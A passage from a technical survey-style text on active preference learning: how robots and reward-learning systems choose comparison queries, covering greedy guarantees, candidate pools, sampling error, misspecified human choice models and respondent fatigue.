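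Bıyık and Sadigh saw possible signs of this problem. In a test system where the control inputs were the features, synthesising one query at a time learned faster than choosing batches from a pool. In two harder tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing an object into a basket, synthesis did poorly, and they suspect that the search got stuck. The evidence is indirect because the search was maximising volume removal, whose true maximum is a useless query with identical options.

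Synthesizing questions is much easier without dynamics. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026), people choose between two points in an abstract space and prefer the one closer to their ideal. If the belief about that ideal is Gaussian, the method places the points on opposite sides of the belief's mean, along the direction in which the belief is widest. Only the distance between the points needs a numerical search. A robot can't use this shortcut because there may be no feasible trajectories with the required features.

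A high-scoring query may also show a trajectory too strange for the person to understand and answer. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) therefore adds a term for realism to the score. Too much weight on this term keeps the search away from informative but unusual trajectories. With the term added, the program no longer maximises the objective in the theorem.

### The guarantee for a nearly best question

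The guarantee of Golovin and Krause weakens gradually when the search is imperfect. A question with at least 1/α of the best available benefit closes at least 1/(αk) of the gap to the best k-question policy, instead of 1/k. After ℓ such questions, the guaranteed share of that policy's value is

1 − e^(−ℓ/(αk))

| α | Guaranteed share after k questions | Questions needed to guarantee 63% |
|---|---|---|
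| 1 | 63% | k |
| 2 | 39% | 2k |
| 4 | 22% | 4k |
| 10 | 10% | 10k |

The search can be better at some steps than at others. If each step has its own α, the average of 1/α replaces 1/α in the formula. A search that alternates between the best question and a worthless one therefore still guarantees 39%. The same reasoning applies to information gain with noisy answers, but the guarantee is then relative to the best list of questions fixed in advance.

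For a system that keeps asking until it reaches a target, α multiplies the bound on the expected number of questions. In *A Tight Bound for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, Hellerstein, Kletenik and Parthasarathy (2021) prove a bound of α(ln(Q/η) + 1) times the expected number of questions the best policy asks, where Q is the target value and η is the smallest possible gap between Q and the value of an unfinished record. Their proof requires the outcomes of different choices to be independent, and answers to comparison queries are not independent because they all depend on the same w. Golovin and Krause's squared bound doesn't need independence, but it also grows in proportion to α.

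### Why nobody knows α

To establish α, we need an upper limit on the score of the best possible question. A local search finds one question whose score small changes would not improve, but it doesn't limit how high scores could be elsewhere in the space. Checking every combination of ten settings for each of the 20 inputs in the driving task would mean scoring 10²⁰ questions.

An answer between two options carries at most one bit, which limits how large α can be. If the search finds a question worth 0.25 bits, α is at most 4 and the theorem guarantees 22%. This guarantee adds nothing, because a system that gains 0.25 bits per question already has 25% of the most that any strategy could gain. Later, when the search may find only 0.02 bits, α could be as large as 50.

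Searching over feature differences directly might give a tighter limit, because they are the only part of the query that affects the score. With four features, that space is small enough to search thoroughly. However, the highest-scoring difference may be one that the robot can't produce, and ruling out such differences requires accounting for the dynamics again.

For volume removal, we know the best possible score because identical options always reach it. A question with a 40–60 split scores 48%, compared with 50% for identical options, so α is 1.04 and the guaranteed share is 62%. The theorem's guarantee is therefore nearly as strong as it can be for volume removal, even though that objective is a poor measure of learning. For information gain, α remains unknown.

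### Scores that are too high

Even an exact search would maximise an estimate of the score rather than the true score, because the system computes each score from M sampled weight vectors. The errors may be small for most questions, but the search picks the question with the highest estimate, which is usually too high because of sampling error.

Suppose a belief consists of 50 groups of weights, each with 2% of the mass, and each of 50 questions separates a different group from all the others. If answers are error-free, every question is worth 0.14 bits. With 100 samples, a group contains two on average, but the fullest group typically contains about six. The program then estimates that the question about this group separates 6% of the belief from the rest, and scores it at 0.33 bits, more than twice its true value. With 1,000 samples, the fullest group contains about 30 instead of the expected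 20, and the score falls to 0.19 bits.

The overestimate doesn't affect the choice in this case, since all the questions are equally good. But suppose one group has 6% of the mass and 47 others have 2% each. The question about the large group is worth 0.33 bits, and the others are still worth 0.14 each. With 100 samples, the program picks one of the worse questions nearly half the time, but with 1,000 it almost never does.

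Inflated scores also affect the stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues, which ends the questioning when the best question's score is lower than its cost. With 50 equal groups and a cost of 0.2 bits, the rule would stop immediately if the scores were exact, but would almost always continue if they were estimated from 100 samples.

Golovin and Krause's theorem still gives a useful guarantee if these errors are small, because choosing a question within ε of the best lowers the guarantee by at most ε each time. Suppose the estimated benefits of 500,000 questions must all be within 0.005 of the truth with 95% probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the system needs about 336,000 independent samples. ε is then twice the error, or 0.01, so ten questions lower the guarantee by at most 0.1, out of a total possible benefit of 1. With 1,000 samples, the inequality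 allows errors of 0.09, so ε is about 0.18 and the deduction for ten questions is about 1.8, which is more than the total possible benefit.

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues searched 500,000 random queries with only 100 samples, and information gain still learned faster than volume removal in all four simulated tasks. Hoeffding's inequality gives a worst-case bound, so the sampling error in practice may be much smaller than the bound. A system could also reduce the inflation with little extra computation by rescoring the top few questions on a fresh set of samples.

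Accurate scores take more computation when the reward model is more flexible. With a linear reward, one sampled weight vector w gives the reward of every trajectory. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over reward functions that need not be linear, and has to sample from it many times for each trajectory.

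### Choosing from a candidate pool

A common fix is to generate a large pool of queries in advance, compute their feature differences once, and score every query at each step. Because the pool is finite, the program can find the query with the highest estimated score exactly. The trajectories can also be longer, because the program only has to simulate them, not optimise them.

However, the theorem now compares the greedy rule only with the best policy that uses the same pool. To extend the guarantee to all possible trajectories, we would need to know that the best question in the pool always has at least 1/α of the benefit of the best question anywhere, where α is the same unknown as before.

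A pool of 500,000 random queries has a 99.3% chance of including at least one of the top 0.001% of queries that the same random process would generate. Whether those top queries are good enough depends mostly on the number of features and on how widely the generator spreads its trajectories. Suppose feature differences are spread evenly, and a query is good only if each difference falls in a particular tenth of its range. With four features, one query in 10,000 qualifies, so the pool contains about 50. With eight features, only one in 100 million does, so the pool probably contains none.

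An even spread is also unusual, and Bıyık and Sadigh had to design their test system specially to get one. Random control inputs often produce aimless motion, and if very few random throws land in a basket, we can learn little from the pool about how much the person cares about the basket.

The pool must still contain useful questions once the belief is narrow. If all plausible weights lie within 1° of one direction in four dimensions, about 2% of random feature differences still divide them, which amounts to 11,000 queries in the pool. But the reward gap in such a query is at most 3.5% of the length of its feature difference. The query is therefore nearly a tie unless that difference is very large, and random inputs may produce few differences that large.

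In simulations by Nadagouda and colleagues, learning was faster with synthesised queries than with queries from a pool built from 500 items. When the task was to tune a wheeled robot's controller, synthesis was the best method in every experiment, although the pool came close in some. The program could set the items and controller parameters freely, so these results show how much worse a pool can do when synthesis is easy, which it isn't for trajectories.

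They also tested a hybrid that synthesises a query, finds the items nearest to it and scores only pairs of those. In ten dimensions, it did as well as scoring every pair with 500 items, but with 100 items it eventually stopped improving. Scoring every pair worked better with the same 100 items, so the pool still contained useful questions that the hybrid missed. Two items can each be close to the synthesised ones and still form a very different comparison.

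*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) synthesizes questions differently, using the controller learned so far to generate new pairs of trajectories. This avoids aimless motion, but it makes the questions depend on the current estimate. The paper leaves adding an exploration term to future work.

Speed is the main practical argument for pools. Bıyık and colleagues report that participants in an earlier study of synthesised queries raised concerns that the system was slow. Bıyık and Sadigh measured the average time per query with 1,000 belief samples, and the last column multiplies their figures by 30.

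| Task | Synthesised one at a time | From a pool of 500,000, in batches of ten | Total for 30 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79 s | 5.3–5.7 s | 40 min against about 3 min |
| Landing a spacecraft | 177 s | 4.1–4.2 s | 89 min against 2 min |
| Driving up a hill | 96 s | 3.8–4.0 s | 48 min against 2 min |
| Swimming robot | 189 s | 3.8–4.1 s | 94 min against 2 min |
| Tossing an object | 149 s | 3.8–4.3 s | 75 min against 2 min |

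These times are from 2018, and the faster method used both a pool and batches, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that this may bias the result. They argue that a pool without batches would still be slow because the program would have to sample the belief again after every answer. The computation needed for scoring also grows in proportion to the numbers of queries in the pool, samples and features. With 500,000 queries, 1,000 samples and four features, scoring takes about two billion multiplications per step.

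### Several questions at once

Asking questions in batches of ten means the person doesn't have to wait after every answer, and several people with similar preferences can answer in parallel. But the system can't use answers from a batch to choose other questions in that batch. For example, finding a person's favourite speed among 1,024 possible values takes ten error-free answers if each question halves the remaining range. Ten questions fixed in advance can only divide the range into 11 parts, so the same search takes three batches and nearly 30 answers.

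Finding the best batch is also impractical. Biyik and colleagues calculate that choosing ten queries from a shortlist of 200 would require evaluating about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ combinations. Taking the ten highest-scoring queries tends to produce near-duplicates, so their methods accept somewhat lower scores to get more varied questions.

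## What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

Every expected benefit in the greedy theorems, including that of the best policy, is an average over the system's own belief and choice model. If the belief or the choice model is wrong, the bound compares how the two policies would do with the person the system assumes, and the real person may respond quite differently.

Golovin and Krause's allowance for a slightly wrong prior helps little here, because errors in the choice model multiply with each answer. If the model underestimates the probability of each of 30 answers by a factor of 1.2, it underestimates the probability of all 30 together by a factor of 237. An error that large would reduce the 63% guarantee to at most 0.4%.

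### What can be wrong

A wrong rationality coefficient is often the mildest error. The Boltzmann choice model depends on β and w only through their product, so a system that sets β to twice its true value can learn weights half as long and still give every answer the right probability. The error matters when the length of w can't compensate. Suppose the only candidates are w and −w, the two options in every query differ by one unit of reward under either candidate, and the system assumes β = 3 for a person with β = 1. After one answer, the system is 95% sure of the sign but right only 73% of the time. It may also ask questions that are too hard. At β = 30, the near-tie "4.9 or 5.1 m/s?" would score nearly a full bit. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) avoids fixing β by giving it a prior and learning it along with the reward.

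A missing feature is harder to compensate for. If the person cares about comfort and Φ does not include it, no setting of the other weights can reproduce their answers in general.

The choice model can also have the wrong form. For example, people may weigh losses more heavily than gains or think only about the near future. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested reward inference in random decision problems and a driving simulation, and found that assuming Boltzmann choice greatly harmed inference when the person was irrational in some other way. In many cases, a model with the right type of irrationality but the wrong parameter did much better than the Boltzmann model. A system can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that some of these errors are very harmful and others make no difference on average. Comparisons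 are less prone to these errors than demonstrations, because the person sees the options side by side.

### Different questions, different rewards

With a correct model, the true weights are the best fit to the answers whatever the system asks, so the choice of questions mainly affects how quickly it finds them. With a wrong model, no weights fit everything. As answers accumulate, the estimate settles on the weights that fit best on average over the questions asked:

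ŵ = the w that minimises Σ_Q s(Q) · KL( true answer probabilities for Q ‖ P(answer | Q, w) )

Here s(Q) is the share of questions that were Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The selection rule determines s(Q), so two rules can lead to different learned rewards for the same person.

Suppose the true reward is x + 2z, where x is speed and z is comfort, but the system's model includes only x. The person follows the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1, and the system uses the correct β. In one kind of question, ξ₁ is faster by 1 and equally comfortable, so the true reward gap is +1. In the other, ξ₁ is faster by 1 but less comfortable by 1, so the true gap is 1 − 2 = −1.

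| Questions asked | How often the person picks ξ₁ | Estimated weight on speed |
|---|---|---|
| All with equal comfort | 73% | +1 |
| Three quarters with equal comfort | 62% | +0.47 |
| Half and half | 50% | 0 |
| All with less comfort | 27% | −1 |

More answers only make the system more certain of whichever value the mix of questions produces. After the half-and-half mix, it would conclude that the person doesn't care about speed at all.

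In this table the system can't tell the two kinds of question apart, since both differ by 1 in x. Greedy selection makes the problem worse when a visible feature, such as speed, is correlated with the hidden one, such as comfort. For example, 90% of the comparisons in a candidate pool might differ by 1 in speed and not at all in comfort. In the other 10%, one option is 3 units faster but 3 units less comfortable, so its reward is lower by 3. If weights of +1 and −1 are equally likely, each large speed difference is expected to give 0.72 bits and each small one 0.16, so greedy information gain asks only about the large ones. It learns a weight of −1, which predicts the wrong preference in 90% of the pool. Random questions give a weight of about +0.16, which is a poor estimate but has the right sign for 90% of the pool.

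### How much harm active selection does

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, using simulated choices about money. They generated 200 gambles, each with one possible gain and one possible loss, and asked whether the simulated person preferred each one to no change. The system assumed expected utility theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability. It asked 100 questions, chosen either by information gain or at random. They then scored its predictions for all 200 gambles and repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

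When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than asking random questions, and both methods ended up with the best fit. When the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which distorts probabilities and treats losses differently from gains, information gain gave systematically worse predictions than random questions. The difference was generally larger for people who were further from the assumed model. Random questions had the advantage of coming from the same distribution as the test.

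Assuming that people's choices were noisier than they were reduced the harm. In a similar test with regression, increasing the assumed noise tenfold removed it. Sloman and colleagues then kept the original questions, changed only the noise used for learning, and got nearly the same improvement. So the benefit came almost entirely from more cautious updates, not better questions. But more cautious updates also mean that the system learns less from the same number of answers.

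Small errors in the model of the person need not cause large errors in the inferred reward, at least with demonstrations, but they can. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) construct a worst case in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction distorts the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that appear in the data, so it is unlikely to arise by chance.

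They also prove a reassuring bound. Suppose the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least c in every direction. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person and the model.

In a spacecraft-landing game, the reward error fell steadily as the assumed model of human play came closer to one built from 10 people's demonstrations.

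This bound does not apply directly to comparison queries. With two or more weights, moving w at right angles to a query's feature difference leaves the answer's probability unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero. The average also covers only situations that occur in the data. Hong and colleagues' system did not choose its data, whereas active selection may concentrate on the queries where the model is most wrong.

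A greedy method that does worse than random questions doesn't necessarily have a wrong model of the person. In Park and Collins's simulations of people comparing settings of an assistive robot, greedy information gain needed more queries than random selection at the highest number of outcome features they tried, even though the simulated rewards came from the family the system assumed.

### When active questions still win

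Unrepresentative questions can sometimes offset a model's error. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) splits a prediction's error into the error of the best prediction the model class allows and the difference between that prediction and the learned one. Squaring the sum of these two parts gives an extra term equal to twice their product. If the parts have opposite signs, this term is negative and the errors partly cancel.

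The selection rule R-IDeA multiplies information gain by two factors. One favours questions that make the whole set more representative of the situations where the system will be used. The other favours questions where the current prediction is far from an estimate of the best available one, because learning from them should leave errors that cancel out. When the models were deliberately wrong, R-IDeA's questions led to better predictions than random questions or those chosen by ordinary information gain in polynomial regression, locating sound sources and choosing when to take blood samples. In the last two tasks, its questions were the least representative of any method's, so representativeness alone can't explain the result.

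The evidence for R-IDeA is mixed, though. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) ran their own blood-sampling task with other kinds of model error, and R-IDeA's errors were so much higher than the other methods' that the graph omits them. In their location task, ordinary information gain performed well when the assumed noise distribution was only slightly wrong. These results show that active selection can work with a wrong model, but not that it usually does for comparison queries. None of Tang and colleagues' tests involved preferences, and the gambling experiment is evidence against it.

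### Features the person didn't attend to

A robot often starts from demonstrations and then refines its belief with comparison queries. While demonstrating how to carry a coffee cup, a person may keep it upright but forget to keep it away from someone nearby. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, call such neglected features underspecified. They describe attention by giving each feature l its own rationality coefficient β_l, so the probability of choosing ξ is proportional to

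exp( Σ_l β_l w_l Φ_l(ξ) )

The person's behaviour depends only on the products β_l w_l, so a robot that assumes equal attention to every feature will mistake inattention to a feature for indifference to it. The robot then starts asking questions while confident in a wrong belief.

Their remedy uses an earlier method that sorts the features into well-taught, underspecified and irrelevant ones. The robot fits a Gaussian to the belief it formed from the demonstrations and edits it:

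- For well-taught features, it keeps what the demonstrations showed.
- For underspecified features, it discards the demonstrations and makes the belief flat.
- For irrelevant features, it concentrates the weights near zero.

Information gain then selects questions about the underspecified features without any change to the formula, because most of the remaining uncertainty is there.

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm in two scenes, each with four relevant features and four distractors. They scored the learned reward by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest. The edited prior did 13.0% better than standard active learning after five queries and 11.3% better after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries. The edited prior also led to faster learning than asking random questions or using a rule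 that targeted the underspecified features but kept the unedited belief, so better questions did not make up for starting from a wrong belief.

The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on. The user study tested the ordinary and edited priors, each with and without this explanation. In each of these four conditions, all 12 participants answered ten queries for each of two tasks. The edited prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly (p < 0.001), and combining them helped further (p = 0.002). The explanations made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, but people did not significantly prefer them.

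The study made the problem easier than it would be in practice. The robot always had the correct list of underspecified features, and participants worked towards four stated objectives instead of their own preferences. No group got random questions, so the human results test the prior and the explanations but not active selection. In the simulations, the robot had to predict the list. When it mistook a well-taught feature for an underspecified one, it threw away good information and got a worse start.

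Directing a person's attention also changes what can be learned from their answers. When one feature was underspecified, the version with explanations improved at first, then got worse with more queries. People who attend only to distance from the bystander give no information about how much that distance matters relative to keeping the cup upright. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as features are resolved, but they have not tested this.

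### More cautious scores

Several methods build doubt about the model into the selection rule. Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree (2023), in *Gibbs optimal design of experiments*, and Barlas and colleagues replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function. In its simplest form, this means raising each answer's probability to a power ω:

b_new(w) ∝ P(answer | query, w)^ω · b(w)

With ω = 0.6, an answer that would normally multiply the odds by 2.7 multiplies them by 1.8. Barlas and colleagues' score, the Gibbs expected information gain, measures how much this cautious update is expected to change the belief. It gives less influence to answers that seem to come from outside the model.

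In a test with a simulated shopper who chose between baskets of goods, the method had low error with ten questions and ω = 0.6. This held when the model was correct, when some answers were outliers and when the noise distribution was wrong. In the blood-sampling task, the robust methods learned more slowly than the standard one when the model was correct. With ω = 0.2, the simple power version got worse with more data when the model was wrong. Few methods exist for choosing ω before there are any data. A more elaborate loss handled outliers better, but it requires the derivative of the answer's probability with respect to the answer, which doesn't exist for a choice between two options.

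Raising probabilities to a power doesn't correct for a missing feature. It multiplies every answer's log-probability by the same number, so the best-fitting weights for a given set of questions don't change. In the half-and-half example, the estimate is still 0, but the belief around it is wider.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) chooses the design with the highest information gain under the least favourable departure from the model. The resulting score is a variant of information gain called Sibson's α-mutual information. The paper proves high-probability guarantees about the true value of this score, but these do not guarantee that a greedy sequence of questions comes close to the best policy.

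### A broader model

A more direct remedy is to include more features or allow more kinds of reward. In Park and Collins's simulations, leaving out relevant features increased the error sharply, while adding irrelevant ones increased it modestly. When the true rewards were nonlinear, a linear model's error leveled off above 10%, while a Gaussian process kept improving. After 1,000 queries, the Gaussian process had an error of 6.9% for simulated people whose rewards came from the family of functions it assumed, and between 6.4% and 7.7% for those whose rewards came from other families. But 1,000 queries would take 33 hours at the two minutes per query that Park and Collins assume.

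A more flexible reward function can't make up for a missing feature. A curved reward over speed might fit a pool in which comfort always depends on speed in the same way, but it makes the same prediction for any two comparisons with the same speeds, so it can't fit answers that differ because of comfort.

### Random questions, reweighting and checks

Tang and colleagues' bound on prediction error multiplies the model's error by the largest ratio of how often a situation occurs in use to how often it occurs in training. The bound requires every possible question to have some chance of being asked. A purely greedy rule can give many questions no chance, which makes the ratio infinite. If a fraction ρ of the questions is drawn at random from situations that occur in use, the ratio is at most 1/ρ, so drawing one question in five this way limits it to 5.

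A few random questions may hardly change the estimate, though. In the pool with large and small speed differences, replacing 20% of the greedy questions with random ones only moves the weight from −1 to −0.82. The system must also reweight the answers by how common each kind of question is in the pool. Each answer about a small difference then counts five times and each answer about a large one counts about an eighth, which brings the estimate to +0.16. But the 100 answers now carry only about as much information as 22 equally weighted ones, so the 80 greedy questions add very little. Even then, the estimate is only the best fit of a model that leaves out comfort.

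Random questions are more useful for detecting errors in the model, because the system can hold out their answers and compare them with its predictions. In the same pool, a system that has learned a weight of −1 predicts that the person will pick the faster option in about 25% of random comparisons, but the person does so in 66%. If the system held out ten random questions and raised an alarm when the person picked the faster option at least six times, it would detect this error 78% of the time. If the model were correct, the false alarm rate would be 2%.

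Active selection can become useful again once a check has located the problem. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) studies comparisons whose answers are systematically biased in some contexts, and proves a lower limit on the loss of any system with a fixed number of questions. If a reliable signal flags those contexts, as the theorem assumes, an adaptive system can concentrate its questions there and use a simple majority test.

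Comparing the system's predictions with the person's overall choices can fail to reveal a missing feature. After the half-and-half mix, the system predicts 50% for every query, and the person does pick the faster option half the time overall, so this check can't distinguish a missing feature from random answers. Repeating a single query can, because a person who cares about comfort will pick the faster option 73% or 27% of the time, depending on the query, instead of 50%. But detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 34 repeats, and the person's answers may change during such a long session.

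## What happens when the person tires or changes during questioning?

During a long session, people get tired, get used to the task, and sometimes change their minds about what they want. The guarantee for information gain assumes that answers are independent given the reward. Every greedy guarantee also assumes that a set of questions has the same value in any order. Both assumptions can fail when the person changes.

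*Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments* (Campbell, Boeri and colleagues, 2015) describes two kinds of order effect. With position dependence, an answer depends on how many questions came before it, as when the person steadily tires. The order of questions then matters, but answers can still be independent given the reward if the system knows how accuracy changes. With precedent dependence, an answer depends on what the earlier questions were, as in anchoring, where the person judges each new option against one they saw earlier.

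Answers also stop being independent when earlier ones influence later ones. Suppose two questions test the same thing, and the person is right 75% of the time when answering afresh but repeats their first answer half the time. If we treat two matching answers as independent, the odds that they are right appear to be 9 to 1, but the true odds are 4.2 to 1.

### What a late answer is worth

If the person answers correctly 95% of the time, a question that splits the belief in half gives 1 − h(0.95) = 0.71 bits. If accuracy later falls to 75%, such a question gives only 0.19 bits, so the system needs almost four late answers to learn as much as it did from one early answer. In the Boltzmann choice model, this drop in accuracy means β has fallen to 37% of its starting value.

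A system that still assumes 95% accuracy multiplies the odds by 19 after each late answer, when it should multiply them by 3. If one early answer is right and two late ones are wrong, it favours the wrong reward by 19 to 1. A system using the correct accuracies would favour the right one by 2.1 to 1.

Such late answers do harm on average if the system still uses the person's earlier accuracy. We can score a belief by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. Starting from 50–50, an answer with 75% accuracy raises this score by 0.19 bits on average if the system uses the correct accuracy, but lowers it by 0.14 bits if the system still uses 95%. At that setting, answers lower the score on average whenever the true accuracy is below 78%. The greedy rule still assigns the question a value of 0.71 bits.

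### Two questions in two orders

Suppose question A compares two similar motions and takes concentration. The person gets it right 95% of the time when fresh, but only 75% of the time after another question. Question B is easy, so accuracy falls only from 98% to 97%. Each question reveals the sign of a different weight, and both signs are equally likely.

| Order | First answer (bits) | Second answer (bits) | Total (bits) |
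|---|---|---|---|
| B, then A | 0.86 | 0.19 | 1.05 |
| A, then B | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.52 |

The greedy rule starts with B because B gives more information right away, but in total it gets 69% of the information the other order would give. If the person didn't tire, both orders would give 1.57 bits.

The fraction can also fall below the guaranteed 63%. Suppose accuracy on A drops from 99% to pure guessing after the first question, while accuracy on B stays at 99.5%. The greedy rule asks B first and gets at most 0.99 bits, even if it asks B again. Asking A first and then B gives 1.87 bits, so greedy selection gets at most 53% of the information available.

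If people improve with practice, the better order can be the reverse, with an unimportant question first as a warm-up.

### Evidence on fatigue

Most of this evidence comes from discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people repeatedly choose between options such as two routes with different tolls and travel times. Economists analyse the answers with the Boltzmann choice model and call its rationality coefficient the scale. In an often-cited 1994 study, Bradley and Daly found that the scale fell significantly over a survey of up to 16 two-option questions.

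Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, looked for the same effect in five surveys with a total of 7,159 people. They gave each position t in the survey its own scale α_t, with α₁ = 1, and held the weights constant. Each person got the questions in a random order, so hard questions could not be concentrated at the end. The table shows the results for eight of their nine samples.

| Sample | People | Questions each | Scale at the last question |
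|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta drivers, sample 1 | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Atlanta drivers, sample 2 | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 |
| Atlanta drivers, sample 3 | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 |
| Rail travel | 397 | 15 | 1.61 |
| Danish commuters | 472 | up to 8 | 1.21 |
| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | up to 8 | 0.61 |
| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 |
| Sydney non-commuters | 205 | 16 | 1.09 |

Only three of these values differ significantly from 1: the increases in Atlanta samples 2 and 3, and the decrease among Danish non-commuters. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the decrease, since the scale fell to 0.35 at the second question and then partly recovered. Hess and colleagues attribute the decrease to people choosing the left-hand option very often in the first question, which made their answers predictable but revealed little about time or cost. In the ninth sample, of 304 Australian commuters who each answered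 16 questions, they saw possible signs of learning and none of fatigue.

Other studies do find fatigue. Campbell and colleagues asked 624 people in Ireland 16 questions each about protecting rare fish. In the model where only the scale could change, the scale was 12% lower in the last four questions than in the four before. That drop would lower a person's accuracy from 95% to 93%, and the even-split question would still give 0.63 bits. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, found that people who answered by mail stayed consistent, while the quality of online answers declined. The rail survey was also online, but its scale did not fall.

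Some of the disagreement may come from the statistical models. *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited* (Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene, 2014) shows that the size of the measured effect depends on how the model treats differences between people. If a model gives everyone the same weights, for instance, it counts real differences in taste as noise.

People may also learn before they tire. Hess and colleagues cite one study in which the scale rose over the first nine questions and then fell, and another in which it began to fall after six. In an experiment with 96 questions, the scale also rose before it fell. A session of eight questions could therefore end before fatigue begins.

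### When the weights change

A lower β doesn't change which option the person tends to prefer. But people can also change how much each feature matters to them, and then no single w describes the whole session.

Hess and colleagues tested for this by fitting separate weights at each position. In five of the eight samples in the table, separate weights described the answers significantly better than a change in scale alone. They report the same for both Sydney samples, but they counted 34 extra parameters in the test, while their own formula gives 90. With 90, neither result is significant at the 5% level. Most of the changes in weights looked random, though rail travellers became more sensitive to time, cost and safety, by different amounts.

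Averages can also hide large changes in a few people. Campbell and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of their respondents kept the same preferences and the same consistency throughout. About half of the rest changed their preferences, and the other half changed in consistency. For those whose preferences shifted late in the survey, the estimated weight on cost was about 60 times as large in the last four questions as in the middle four. They may have started to choose mostly on price because it was an easy way to finish. A system that only lowered β would interpret these answers incorrectly.

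Anchoring can fade with practice. Hess and colleagues describe a study by Bateman and others in which people repeatedly said what a good was worth to them. Their early answers showed anchoring and inconsistencies, but both disappeared after several valuations.

### From surveys to robots

These surveys all asked about travel, internet service or the environment. Watching two robot motions or reading two long answers from a language model takes a different kind of effort, so the survey figures are only a rough guide. Robot sessions can also be much longer. In Merker and colleagues' study of underspecified features, each participant answered 80 queries across all conditions, five times as many as in the longest survey in the table.

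The 1994 study that found fatigue may come closest to how a robot questions people. Each person compared random pairs from the same nine options until their answers implied a complete ranking. Hess and colleagues suspect that seeing the same options repeatedly caused the boredom. Some robot systems also repeat options. The one Wilde and colleagues tested showed the current best path in every query.

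Fatigue is also harder to measure when the system selects the questions. As the belief narrows, the remaining questions tend to be closer to ties, so people make more mistakes late in the session even if they aren't tired. Randomising the order would separate the two effects, but a greedy system can't do that because each question depends on the answers so far. It could instead ask some questions from a fixed list at random points in the session.

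### Short sessions and breaks

The simplest response is to stop before accuracy changes much. Choosing questions greedily by information gain is then still approximately guaranteed to get about 63% of the information in the best list of the same length. But the system can't learn much in a short session. At 95% accuracy, eight questions give at most 5.7 bits, while locating the weights among the 160,000 cells of the earlier grid takes 17.3 bits, or at least 25 questions.

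One way to ask more questions is to spread them over several sessions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) focuses on systems that keep working while they wait for answers, so the person doesn't always have to be present. The theorem can cover several sessions together only if the person's preferences stay the same between them.

Breaks within a session may also help. *Response to OMB's “Initial Review”* (2009), a reply to the US budget office about a planned internet survey, reports some fatigue over eight questions. It proposes describing each option with four features instead of five and adding an open-ended question halfway through as a break from choosing. However, a short rest relieves only some kinds of tiredness, and the order of questions can still matter.

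Another option is to learn more from each comparison. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also ask people which features of each option they prefer. In their user study, this did not significantly increase the effort of answering. If the extra answers are reliable, the system needs fewer comparisons, which reduces the effort per session but doesn't show that a person's accuracy stays constant during the session.

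### Check questions and an "about equal" option

A system can look for fatigue by repeating early questions at the end. If accuracy stays at 95%, the two answers agree about 90% of the time, and if it falls to 75%, they agree 73% of the time. If the system repeats five questions and raises an alarm when at least two answers differ, it would detect this fall only 42% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 7%. Detection would be less likely if people remembered their first answers. The system can use these checks to decide whether to stop or to trust late answers less, but they add no guarantee about the questions it has already asked.

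An "about equal" option gives the person an alternative to guessing. Someone who is right 75% of the time may know the answer half the time and guess at random otherwise. If they choose "about equal" instead of guessing, the even-split question gives 0.5 bits instead of 0.19.

This only works if people notice when they are guessing and the system interprets the answer correctly. A system that treats "about equal" as a sign of a small reward gap will underestimate a tired person's reward weights. If every definite answer were correct, these answers would rule out rewards permanently, as in the noise-free theorem. But a tired person would give fewer definite answers, so the order of questions would still matter.

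### Rising costs

The system can also apply a larger penalty to each successive question to represent the person's growing effort. If the penalty depends only on the number of questions so far, it affects when the system stops but not which question it asks next. The penalty also leaves the model of the person's accuracy unchanged, so the system can still overestimate the accuracy of late answers. Stopping when no question's expected benefit exceeds its penalty can end questioning too early even when the penalty is constant, and a rising penalty doesn't fix this.

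They also weaken bounds on total effort, even when all answers are correct. If the first question takes 1 unit of effort, the second 2 and so on, ten questions take 55 units and twenty take 210. A greedy rule that asks twenty questions when the best policy asks ten therefore requires about 3.8 times as much effort.

### Letting β change over time

A more direct approach replaces β in the Boltzmann choice model with a separate coefficient β_t for each position t. Hess and colleagues fitted a model of the same form. With the right values of β_t, the system correctly weights each late answer and scores each question for the person's current state.

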